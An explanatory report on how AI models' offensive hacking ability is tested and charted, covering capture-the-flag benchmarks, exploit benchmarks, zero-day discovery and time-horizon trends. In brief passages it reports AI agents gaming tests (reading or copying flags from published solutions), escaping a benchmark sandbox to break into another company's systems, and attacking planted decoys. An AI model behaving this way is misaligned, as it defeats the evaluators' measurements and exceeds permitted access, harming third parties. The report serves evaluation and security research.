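# Measuring and Charting the Offensive Cyber Capability of AI Models

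## What offensive cyber capability is and how AI models are tested for it

Offensive cyber capability is an AI model's ability to break into or damage computer systems, or to help someone do so, whether or not anyone uses it. AI companies, government institutes and security firms measure it with tests. They present many of the results as charts, such as graphs of scores rising from one model release to the next, or tables of the help a model can give at each stage of an attack. The charts are meant to help people judge when AI-enabled attacks will stop being hypothetical. *Hacking with AI* (2024), a report by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, examined how close AI-assisted or autonomous hacking was. It first divided hacking into separate activities, because a model that writes a convincing fraudulent email may be useless for finding a flaw in a server.

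### The parts of an attack

In an ordinary ransomware attack, a criminal group might pick a mid-sized company and gather public information about it, such as staff names, email addresses and the software it runs. The group gets in by tricking an employee into giving up a password or by exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing machine. This first access usually carries few permissions, so the intruders look for ways to gain more, then move from machine to machine until they reach valuable files. They copy the files, encrypt the originals and demand money. Throughout the attack, they try not to set off alarms. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review backed by about thirty governments, describes much the same sequence as typical.

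The flaw in the internet-facing machine is called a vulnerability. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the word in its glossary entry *vulnerability* to include weak procedures as well as faulty software, but in AI testing it usually means a programming error. An exploit is a working method of abusing a vulnerability, often a short program. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Attackers often do not need a zero-day, because fixes are installed slowly. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, continued to expose systems for weeks after a fix was available.

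Security specialists call the whole sequence an attack chain, and they divide it into stages differently. Lockheed Martin's version has seven stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, adapts that version for testing models. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue has fourteen steps, which DFRLab grouped into five. The exact divisions matter less than which stages are hardest. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks, the stages that have traditionally required the most time, money or skill from attackers. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months. If a model makes an already easy stage easier, the attack as a whole stays about as hard as it was, but if it makes a bottleneck easier, people who lacked the time, money or skill for the attack may now be able to try it.

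### Models, agents and budgets

A language model on its own only produces text, so to attack anything, even in a test, it has to work as an agent. A program gives the model a goal, the model replies with a command, and the program runs the command on a test machine and returns the output. The model then issues further commands until it succeeds or reaches a set limit. Engineers call the program scaffolding. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes scaffolding as the code, architecture and tooling that make a model more capable, and expects it to make attacks far more autonomous.

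Scaffolding can also hold a model back. When the US and UK AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, the version they had was bad at calling tools and formatting its output, so they changed the design of their agent to work around this. Without that change, some of the failures they recorded would have reflected formatting errors and revealed little about the model's hacking ability.

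The allowance is usually a token budget, which caps how many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) an agent may use in one attempt. The size of the budget can decide the result. For *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests new models, reran its evaluations at a range of budgets. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. A tight budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks, around 8% were solved only when models had 10 million tokens or more, and some of those took up to 50 million. AISI advises treating capability as a curve that rises with the budget, and reading any score taken while the curve is still rising as a lower bound.

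A statement such as "the model solved 40% of the tasks" means that the model did so with certain tools, certain scaffolding, and a certain number of tokens and attempts. Two published scores for the same model can therefore differ a good deal without either being wrong.

### Capability, uplift, autonomy and risk

Much confusion about AI and hacking comes from treating capability and uplift as the same thing. Capability, as described above, is what a model can do. Uplift is the improvement an attacker gets from using the model, compared with the same attacker without it. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uplift. A model may let people carry out attacks that were beyond their skill, or it may let them carry out more attacks, faster, at their existing skill level.

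Uplift is a comparison between attackers, so a test of the model alone cannot measure it. A model's test scores can overstate or understate how much it helps an attacker. An expert who could have written the exploit unaided may gain only some hours from a very capable model. A novice may also gain less than expected from the scores, because novices may not notice when the model is wrong. In June 2023 DFRLab gave four people, three of whom had never written code, a series of hacking games to solve with either ChatGPT or a search engine. ChatGPT helped the novices get to working commands sooner, but they were badly placed to notice when its answers were false. Four people are too few to settle much, though the mechanism is plausible. A model that fails a test may still be useful to some attackers. Benchmarks normally score a near miss as zero, and the *International AI Safety Report* points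 out that a person with moderate experience could often supply the missing step.

Autonomy is how much of an attack a model carries out without a person directing each step. Results from late 2025 show that it can lag far behind technical skill. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by the security company Irregular, reports scores on the company's private collection of expert-level problems in finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. On the hardest problems, the best models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Yet Irregular judged those models poor at running an intrusion by themselves. They usually got individual commands right, but over a long operation they drifted from the goal, lost track of what they had learned about the network, and failed to change course when a path was blocked. They would still have been strong assistants to an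 attacker with a clear, well-bounded problem.

That gap has since narrowed. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network without human help in one of ten attempts. The two organizations concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

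Even that result measures only capability and autonomy. Risk depends on how much harm an event would do and how likely it is, according to NIST's definition as restated by ND-ISAC, an information-sharing body for the US defence industry. The simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would have triggered an alert, and contained a route that its builders had put there on purpose. Real networks vary on all of these points. Likelihood also depends on how many people want to attack, what they could already do, and who can get the model. Kimi K3 scored well below the leading American models, but Moonshot had scheduled it for release as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It is quite possible for a weaker model to pose a larger risk than a stronger one whose use is monitored and restricted.

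### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Companies that sell access to a model normally surround it with safeguards. They train the model to refuse some requests, run classifiers (filters that look for signs of misuse) over the traffic, and ban accounts. A tester who leaves these safeguards on cannot tell whether a model failed a task because it was unable to do it or because it refused. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, explains that the institute has used its position as a trusted partner to turn off developers' cyber classifiers, so that it can see the most a model can do. In the Kimi K3 comparison, UK AISI and CAISI likewise disabled the system-level safeguards on the closed American models. Testing without safeguards is also useful because they sometimes fail, and anyone planning for that needs to know what the model can do without them.

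A score from a safeguards-off test does not describe the public product. AISI makes this point about its own configurations, and OpenAI made it about outside evaluations of its models in 2026, which ran with reduced safeguards rather than those used in ordinary deployment. The score also does not measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass, which requires a separate test in which people try to bypass them. On a chart, a line of safeguards-off scores shows the capability available to an attacker who has defeated every protection. Reading it as what any subscriber can do overstates the danger, at least for closed models.

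For open-weight models, measured capability is mostly the same as the capability users can obtain. Monitoring, classifiers and bans require control over access to the model, and AISI notes that developers cannot apply them universally once the weights are public. Refusals learned in training remain in the published weights, but they did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting exploit development or offensive operations during the tests. Its measured capability is therefore close to what anyone with enough hardware and a decent agent can obtain.

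### The starting point in 2024 and early 2025

The first careful assessments found that AI models helped with single stages of an attack but did little more. In early 2024, DFRLab's survey of the evidence found that models helped most clearly with social engineering, or manipulating people, because they could write persuasive emails and generate fake audio or video. They also sped up gathering public information. They did not appear to beat existing tools at discovering vulnerabilities, and there was no evidence that they could complete several phases of an attack without a person. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), published that May, found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks in a way that would tip the balance towards attackers.

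In January 2025 its successor, the *International AI Safety Report*, described "growing but currently limited risks". Models lowered the expertise needed for individual steps, but they were useful for exploitation only with a lot of expert knowledge from the user, and no published system had broken into a real network autonomously. Judging by the report's own figures, this assessment might not hold for long. On tests from a US government competition in finding software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, detected 21% of the vulnerabilities, while its o1 model, released four months later, detected 79%.

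Rodriguez and colleagues published the most systematic baseline in March 2025. They reviewed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, picked out seven common types of attack, and assembled 50 unpublished challenges aimed at the bottlenecks in those attacks. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11: both trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate also varied by skill, from about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities to 40% on avoiding detection and adapting to defences. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at that point mainly added speed and scale to what attackers could already do. The following month, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa wrote in a shorter account, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (2025), that models in isolation were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough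 capabilities.

The score of 11 out of 50 comes from a single model, and the agent had only 30 commands per challenge, so by AISI's reasoning it is a lower bound. But the failures do not seem to be simply due to a lack of time. The model got the syntax of commands wrong, invented parameters, fell back on generic strategies and kept trying small variations on an idea that had already failed. More commands would probably have led to more of the same mistakes, which fits AISI's later finding that older models gain less from a bigger budget than newer ones do. "No breakthrough" seems about right as a judgement on the models of early 2025.

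### Kinds of evidence, and what a scenario chart is

The US National Academies' rapid review, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), found no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI systems perform offensive tasks or for tracking changes over time. Researchers instead rely on several kinds of partial evidence. Capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must retrieve a hidden string, test single skills. Trend lines use such results to chart the length of task that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Cyber ranges, or simulated networks, test whether a model can carry out the stages of an attack in sequence. Experiments with human users measure uplift, which is how much AI assistance improves their performance. Records of real attacks show what criminals and states have done with the tools available to them.

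In this report, a "scenario chart" is any table, ladder, timeline or graph that uses this evidence to place attack scenarios against AI capability, type of attacker or date. No single standard chart has that name. The capability thresholds that AI companies set for themselves count when they link a level of ability to a kind of attack. The summary table in DFRLab's study also counts, because it rates how much AI helps in each phase of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues drew a heatmap with types of attack down the side and the seven stages across the top, and shaded each cell by how much a model might cut the attacker's costs. The heatmap shows defenders where AI is likely to make attacks cheaper, but not how soon or how often anyone will attempt them.

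## Tests built from single hacking tasks

Most published scores for AI hacking ability come from tests in which a model attempts single, self-contained tasks. These tests are cheap to run, a program can mark them, and testers can repeat the same tasks with every new model, so the results are easy to chart. Some tests use invented puzzles, and others use real flaws found in widely used software. By autumn 2026 the best models were at or near full marks on several tests of both kinds, and the harder job now is to work out what a high score proves.

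### How a capture-the-flag task works

The format comes from human competitions. A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a small website, program or encrypted file with a deliberate weakness and a short string of text, the flag, hidden where only a successful attack should reach it. Competitors score points by submitting the flag. Most tasks involve cryptography, web exploitation, forensics, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code) or binary exploitation (taking control of a compiled program).

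Cybench is a public benchmark of challenges from four past competitions. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran its 39 challenges for *Beyond Success Rate*. Each challenge sat in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the attack away from real systems. The agent had three chances to submit a flag, and a program compared each submission with the right answer. The researchers ran every challenge three times and averaged the results, so a model that solved a challenge in two of the three runs earned two thirds of a point.

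Other testers count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its average score is 30%, but its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The average shows how reliable the model is. Pass@k matters more for an attacker who can fail unnoticed and try again, such as someone building an exploit on their own computer, than for an intruder whom a single failed attempt might expose.

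Spending limits and refusals also affect the result. Kassianik and colleagues capped most runs at $2.10 and counted those that reached the cap as failures. Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the challenges, at a cost of $1.16 per solved challenge. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 86.4%, and would have solved 76.1% under a cap of 80 cents. Two newer and generally stronger models came last. Claude Fable 5 scored zero because it refused in all 117 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% after refusing in 106. Because Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures, using those two scores to rank the models by capability would put them in badly the wrong order.

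AISI sorts its own tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them. It has a suite of 96 narrow tasks and uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* breaks down those 70.

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, such as a data analyst's, but little security experience | 18 |
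| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

These levels are fairly loose judgements about people. An earlier AISI publication put the apprentice level at under one year of experience. The levels also fit AI models imperfectly, since AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. "Expert-level" therefore means that a task would normally need a human expert, and a model that solves it may lack an expert's other skills.

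AISI does not publish the details of its high-risk tasks, so the answers are less likely to leak into training data. Irregular, from which AI developers commission tests, also keeps its challenges private. OpenAI used three of Irregular's test suites on its GPT-6 Astra model, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists an Irregular cyber evaluation among the outside checks on Beam, an open-weight model. Because the tasks are private, outsiders cannot check how difficult they are.

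### Scores from 2023 to 2026

In late 2023 the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That rose to just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% in 2025. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that it succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. GPT-5.5 followed soon afterwards and performed similarly. On the hardest tasks, AISI's averages were 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to the South Korean news site Digital Today. GPT-5.5 took less than 11 minutes on one reverse-engineering task that might take a human expert about 12 hours.

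Mythos Preview's two figures, 73% and 68.6%, give some idea of how much these averages can vary between publications. The expert level also has few tasks. The 70-task subset includes only eight expert tasks, so the average changes by 12.5 points depending on whether a model always solves or always fails a single one. These numbers therefore don't show whether GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview was better. The rise from zero to about 70% in a year is far too large to be explained by this variation.

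A single trend line through all of these scores would be misleading, because AISI gave models up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its two easier levels and up to 50 million on its two harder levels. Some of the improvement may also come from better scaffolding. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffolding around a single model and gained nearly 10 percentage points on its development tasks. The improved agent also needed only about 13% as many tokens as the original to reach a 25% success rate. Gains of that size matter when two models have similar scores, but they could account for only a modest part of a rise from 10% to 50%.

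Open-weight models have made similar progress a few months later. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of February 2026 at all four difficulty levels of AISI's narrow tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost at $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. AISI says it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

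By spring 2026 the suite was becoming too easy for the strongest models. Its tasks would take a human expert up to 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted the token limit. These results do not directly conflict with the 73% on expert-level tasks, because a long task need not demand deep expertise, and AISI had by then received a newer version of Mythos Preview.

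A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. A saturated test still shows that a model has passed a certain level, but not by how much. AISI responded by keeping the tight token limit for its trend estimates, including the time horizons it fits to these tasks, because without the limit the success rates were too high for the calculation to work. The published trend figures are therefore lower bounds. OpenAI instead retired both its internal CTF set and CVE-Bench, a public test of web vulnerabilities, when they saturated.

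### Models in live competitions

Testing a model in a live competition partly avoids the problem of leaked answers, because the tasks are new. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three such competitions. In the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the year's most highly rated competitions, it finished 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge, just behind the team ranked third in the world and just ahead of the team ranked seventh. It was in the top three for a third of the event. In the other two competitions, it came 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518.

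GPT-5 solved one cryptography task from ASIS in 35 minutes. Only 32 of the 368 teams solved it, and their median time was almost six hours, counted from when the organisers published it. The fastest human team took 25 minutes, so the model's strength was doing quickly what a good specialist could also do.

Reworr and colleagues describe GPT-5 as outperforming 93% of human experts, which is a stronger claim than the evidence allows. The comparison is with teams, and it counts a team that stopped after solving one easy challenge the same as a team that worked all weekend. GPT-5 also had some human help. The researchers either pasted the tasks into ChatGPT or used OpenAI's coding agent, and when ChatGPT produced a wrong solution, they showed it the error message. Some of the human competitors may well have used AI too. At a different event, Reworr and colleagues observed that at least a quarter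 of participants did.

By the following spring, it had become difficult to find a purely human baseline. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), who run a university competition programme, studied the 2025–26 season in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*. At Insomni'hack, a major competition, the top team solved 27 of 30 challenges using AI. The three unsolved challenges were a file of about eight gigabytes that the tools could not take in, a video game on a physical console, and a task that required players to manipulate the organisers in person. After a beginners' competition whose organisers had thought language models would not be much help, the researchers built an agent that solved twenty challenges in under ten minutes. They interviewed only three people, and much of their other evidence is observation, but the competition results do not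 depend on the interviews.

### Tests on real software flaws

A hacking puzzle may be hard without closely resembling real software. Several newer benchmarks therefore start from vulnerabilities that people found in programs with millions of users, and test whether a model can turn them into working exploits. The vulnerabilities are already public and fixed. The hard part is using a known vulnerability to take control of the machine, which has traditionally required a specialist.

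ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the vulnerability and the later fix, but no example of an attack. A grading program checks for 16 milestones, from reaching the vulnerable code and making V8 crash to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any instructions. If any of five attempts reaches the last milestone, the model earns full credit for that vulnerability. Otherwise it earns the number of milestones it reached, divided by 16. The final score is the average over the 41 vulnerabilities.

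Partial credit makes the score more informative but also easier to misread. A model that reached eight milestones on every flaw would score 50% without taking control of anything. In an assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable American models achieved it on an average of 20. Their average score was 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so they earned more than a quarter of the available marks from incomplete exploits.

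Kimi K3's benchmark score is a little over two fifths of the leaders' level, but it finished no exploits. For an attacker who wants the model to do the whole job, the number of finished exploits is the relevant measure. A skilled attacker who can finish an exploit by hand would care more about the benchmark score. I doubt a newspaper reader would guess from "32%" that the model finished no exploits, and most charts do not show this.

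UK AISI and CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on a chart of overall cyber capability over time. They use a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together from results on many tasks. On their scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. The institutes could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, so its position on the chart is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' positions reflect a wider range of skills. Kimi K3's wider error bar accounts for the smaller number of tasks, but not for the possibility that the model is unusually good or bad at browser exploits in particular.

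ExploitGym is larger and stricter. It has 869 challenges: 502 from ordinary C and C++ programs, 181 from V8 and 186 from the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent starts with the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, it has to run its own code on a separate target machine and bring back a freshly generated flag, so a memorised flag is useless. It gets no credit for an incomplete exploit. A second AI model then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

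### GPT-6 Astra and the meaning of 100%

These results have become difficult to interpret, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows. The model, released in September 2026, was the first that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. Less than two months earlier, the leading American models in the Kimi K3 comparison had averaged about 76%. OpenAI had slightly changed its scoring and test infrastructure in the meantime and says this raised scores a little, but a small increase does not explain the whole difference.

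Astra's results on other tests varied widely. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, it solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test of 22 challenges, Astra solved 10 (45.5%) and Sol solved one. Three things can explain this spread, and each has different implications for judging the threat.

Memorisation worried OpenAI most. The ExploitBench flaws date from after 2023, and people have since written about them publicly, so a recent model's training data may include some of the answers, a problem testers call contamination. OpenAI found one instance. Given the description and fix for one flaw, Astra failed to exploit it. It then recalled a later flaw in the same software and used that to take control. The grader gave it full credit. Astra had shown that it could build a working exploit, but it had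 used a flaw it remembered instead of the one it was assigned.

To find out how much this mattered, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra achieved arbitrary code execution on these much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. This is good evidence that Astra's advantage over Sol is real, since it can't have learned the flaws or their fixes from its training data.

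The comparison is less useful for measuring how much memorization inflated the original 100%. The old test gives partial credit and takes the best of five attempts, whereas OpenAI reported the new one as a rate of completed exploits. Some of the older copies of V8 also lack protections that later copies have, so the recent flaws may be harder to exploit. A lower score on the new set would reflect all of these differences. Separating them would require old and new flaws of matched difficulty, scored the same way.

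SRE-Bench suggests that memorisation cannot fully explain the high scores. Its 262 challenges come from 19 programs written privately so that no model could have seen them, and Astra still solved nearly all of the challenges. The better explanation for that near-perfect score is saturation, meaning that the tasks are within the model's reach. The same is probably true of much of ExploitBench, given that Astra needed so little effort. A model at the ceiling would get the same score whether it was slightly or vastly better than the test required.

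Difficulty explains much of the drop on Sandbox Bench. In ExploitBench, the agent is told where the flaw is and how the maker fixed it. In Sandbox Bench, it gets the source code and has to find a flaw, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra's success also varied with the type of software. It broke four of five runtimes (programs that execute other code), five of 14 programs that read complex file formats, and one of three that control network traffic leaving a system. The percentages are rough because the numbers are small, but the jump from one success to ten is unlikely to be luck.

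### Flaws that nobody knew about

Finding a zero-day in real software is a much stronger demonstration than solving a puzzle, because there is no known answer that could have leaked. It is also no longer rare. According to Reworr and colleagues, AI systems in a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 18 zero-days in widely used open-source software and fixed 11 of them without human intervention. In AISI's April 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited vulnerabilities autonomously, though in controlled environments and at the testers' direction.

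While working on OpenAI's rebuilt version of ExploitBench, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits. OpenAI then tested this ability deliberately on a widely used browser and a hardened operating system. Staff supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra found several previously unknown flaws in each target. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer, which is among the most severe kinds of browser attack. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

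Astra's first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours. The experts then realised that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked it to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. The first success alone would have overstated the result, but because Astra also succeeded against the official version, the objection that the target was artificially easy no longer applies to this test.

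Reports of this kind have weaknesses that benchmarks do not. OpenAI had good reason to withhold product names and attack details, since many systems may remain unpatched and it is disclosing the flaws to the makers, but outsiders therefore cannot yet judge how hard each flaw was to find. A count of discoveries also has no natural denominator, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find or how many attempts failed elsewhere. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds outside support by reporting further zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices, although the company saw no success against its fully hardened targets.

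### What a recovered flag proves

A correct flag is meant to prove that an attack succeeded. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running six leading models on 240 challenges from four public benchmarks, including Cybench. The study examined the log of each attempt to see where the flag first appeared and whether the agent had attacked anything before then. Two AI models from different companies judged the logs. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 logs without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with about 94% of the "genuine solve" verdicts and 87% of the "undemonstrated" ones.

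Of the 1,056 flags the agents recovered, 72.9% followed an attack visible in the log. For another 10.9%, the agent worked out the answer by reasoning alone, and people confirmed that the reasoning was sound. The remaining 16.2% had no adequate support. Only 17 of these came from memorised or published solutions, while in 151 the flag was stored where the agent could simply read it. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models, so Milner and colleagues attribute the problem to the interaction between agent and challenge, not to the challenge alone. In one run, the agent could not connect to its target, so it went to the competition organisers' public code repository, read the official solution and copied the flag.

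Requiring evidence of an attack lowered every model's score by between 17.4% and 22.6%. It also changed the models' ranking, with a correlation of only 0.60 between the old and new orders. The size of the correction depended mainly on the benchmark and hardly on the model. A chart that ranks similar models by their CTF scores is therefore not very reliable, but a fivefold rise over two years would still be clear after a correction of a fifth. The study did not include AISI's private tasks, which may be better or worse built than the public ones.

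Cybench had the highest share of unsupported flags, at 31% of those recovered, and the lowest solve rate, a median of 36% across the six models. Kassianik and colleagues had measured much higher Cybench solve rates for two of those models, 94.1% for GPT-5.5 and 76.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, with a lower spending cap. The two teams used different agents. At least some of the agents that Milner and colleagues ran also could not reach their targets because of network failures, so faults in the test setup probably account for part of the low rate.

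Graders also make mistakes in both directions. When OpenAI used SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 browser-engine flaws that models have to rediscover, it found that the public grading program could not reliably identify which flaw a submission had triggered. This artificially capped scores, so OpenAI replaced the program with an AI agent that investigates the cause. In a more alarming failure, agents running ExploitGym broke into another company's systems. The current version runs offline, partly to prevent cheating and partly to make escape harder. OpenAI later planted decoy targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

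Public solutions may inflate scores more than the small number of memorised flags suggests. Milner and colleagues cite an earlier project, CTFusion, in which agents solved 14.4% of a reused set of old challenges and 6.3% of challenges in live competitions. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, since the live challenges may have been harder. Giving an agent web search nearly doubled its score on old challenges, from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the flags it submitted came from published solutions. A test that uses old public challenges and allows web access therefore partly measures how well an agent searches.

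Testers can address most of these complaints. They can use unpublished tasks, as AISI does, or enter live events, as Reworr and colleagues did. They can also generate fresh flags, cut off the internet and check how the agent got its result. But in this format, someone has always planted the weakness or at least knows it exists, so the agent starts out knowing that an attack is possible, which a real attacker does not. The agent also doesn't have to avoid detection, because nobody is watching. AISI concedes that even its expert-level tasks "only test specific skills in isolation", while a real intrusion can require dozens of steps across many machines.

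## Charts of task length over time

Because the best models score close to full marks on several single-task tests, researchers also chart the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Much of the appeal of these charts is that someone who has never seen a hacking challenge can understand a rise from ten minutes to three hours. Sean Peters wrote in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that their point is "legibility" for policymakers, and they don't give definitive verdicts on risk.

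METR, a research non-profit, introduced the method for software engineering. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Within months, other researchers were making the same kind of chart for hacking.

### How a time horizon is calculated

METR first times people on the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable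 timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

Next, METR runs the model six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time, and checks suspicious runs for cheating. Success normally becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR summarises the decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

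P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and P is one half. b sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and b that best match the recorded successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the same curve in terms of odds. Each doubling of task length divides the model's odds of success by a fixed factor, which is e (about 2.7) when b is 1.

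A hypothetical model has a 50% horizon of 180 minutes and a steepness, b, of 1. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so the model's 80% horizon is 180 divided by 2 to the power 1.386, or about 69 minutes. On a six-hour task, it would succeed about 27% of the time. Converting one horizon into the other requires knowing the steepness. If b were 0.5 instead, the 80% horizon would fall to about 26 minutes, while the 50% horizon would still be 180 minutes.

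Researchers plot each model's horizon against its release date, on a vertical scale where every doubling takes up the same height. Steady exponential growth then looks like a straight line. The slope of the best-fitting line is the number of doublings per month, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time in months. If the invented model's predecessor was released a year earlier and had a horizon of 30 minutes, the horizon grew sixfold in that year, which is about 2.6 doublings, or one every 4.6 months.

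AISI credits METR for the method behind its first cyber chart, and its later work follows the same steps. AISI very likely fits the same curve, although its public accounts do not give the equation. To show the uncertainty, AISI randomly resamples its tasks and runs 1,000 times and recalculates the horizon each time.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone, and METR notes that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on a single task can be far from it. METR's GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. If runs were independent,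 about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but the real share was 83%. An attacker who retries a failed task with the same model will therefore gain less than a calculation that assumes independent attempts would suggest.

### AISI's estimates

AISI calculates its horizons from its suite of narrow hacking tasks. The chart it published in December 2025 starts in early 2023, when the best models had a 50% horizon of less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, the horizon was more than an hour. AISI put the doubling time at roughly eight months and called this an upper bound, so the horizon might have grown faster. Its November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was eight months at both 50% and 80% success.

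In February 2026, AISI estimated a much shorter doubling time of 4.7 months. The estimate covered models released since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. It used an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Horizons that double every 4.7 months grow nearly sixfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold for a doubling time of eight months.

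AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7 in a single winter. AISI describes the change as an acceleration, and that is probably right, but some of the difference comes from changes in which models were included and how AISI estimated the time people need for each task. The earlier chart included models from 2023, and the later estimate left them out. The December chart also relied on experts' guesses about how long each task would take, but by May 2026 AISI had timed people on over a third of its tasks.

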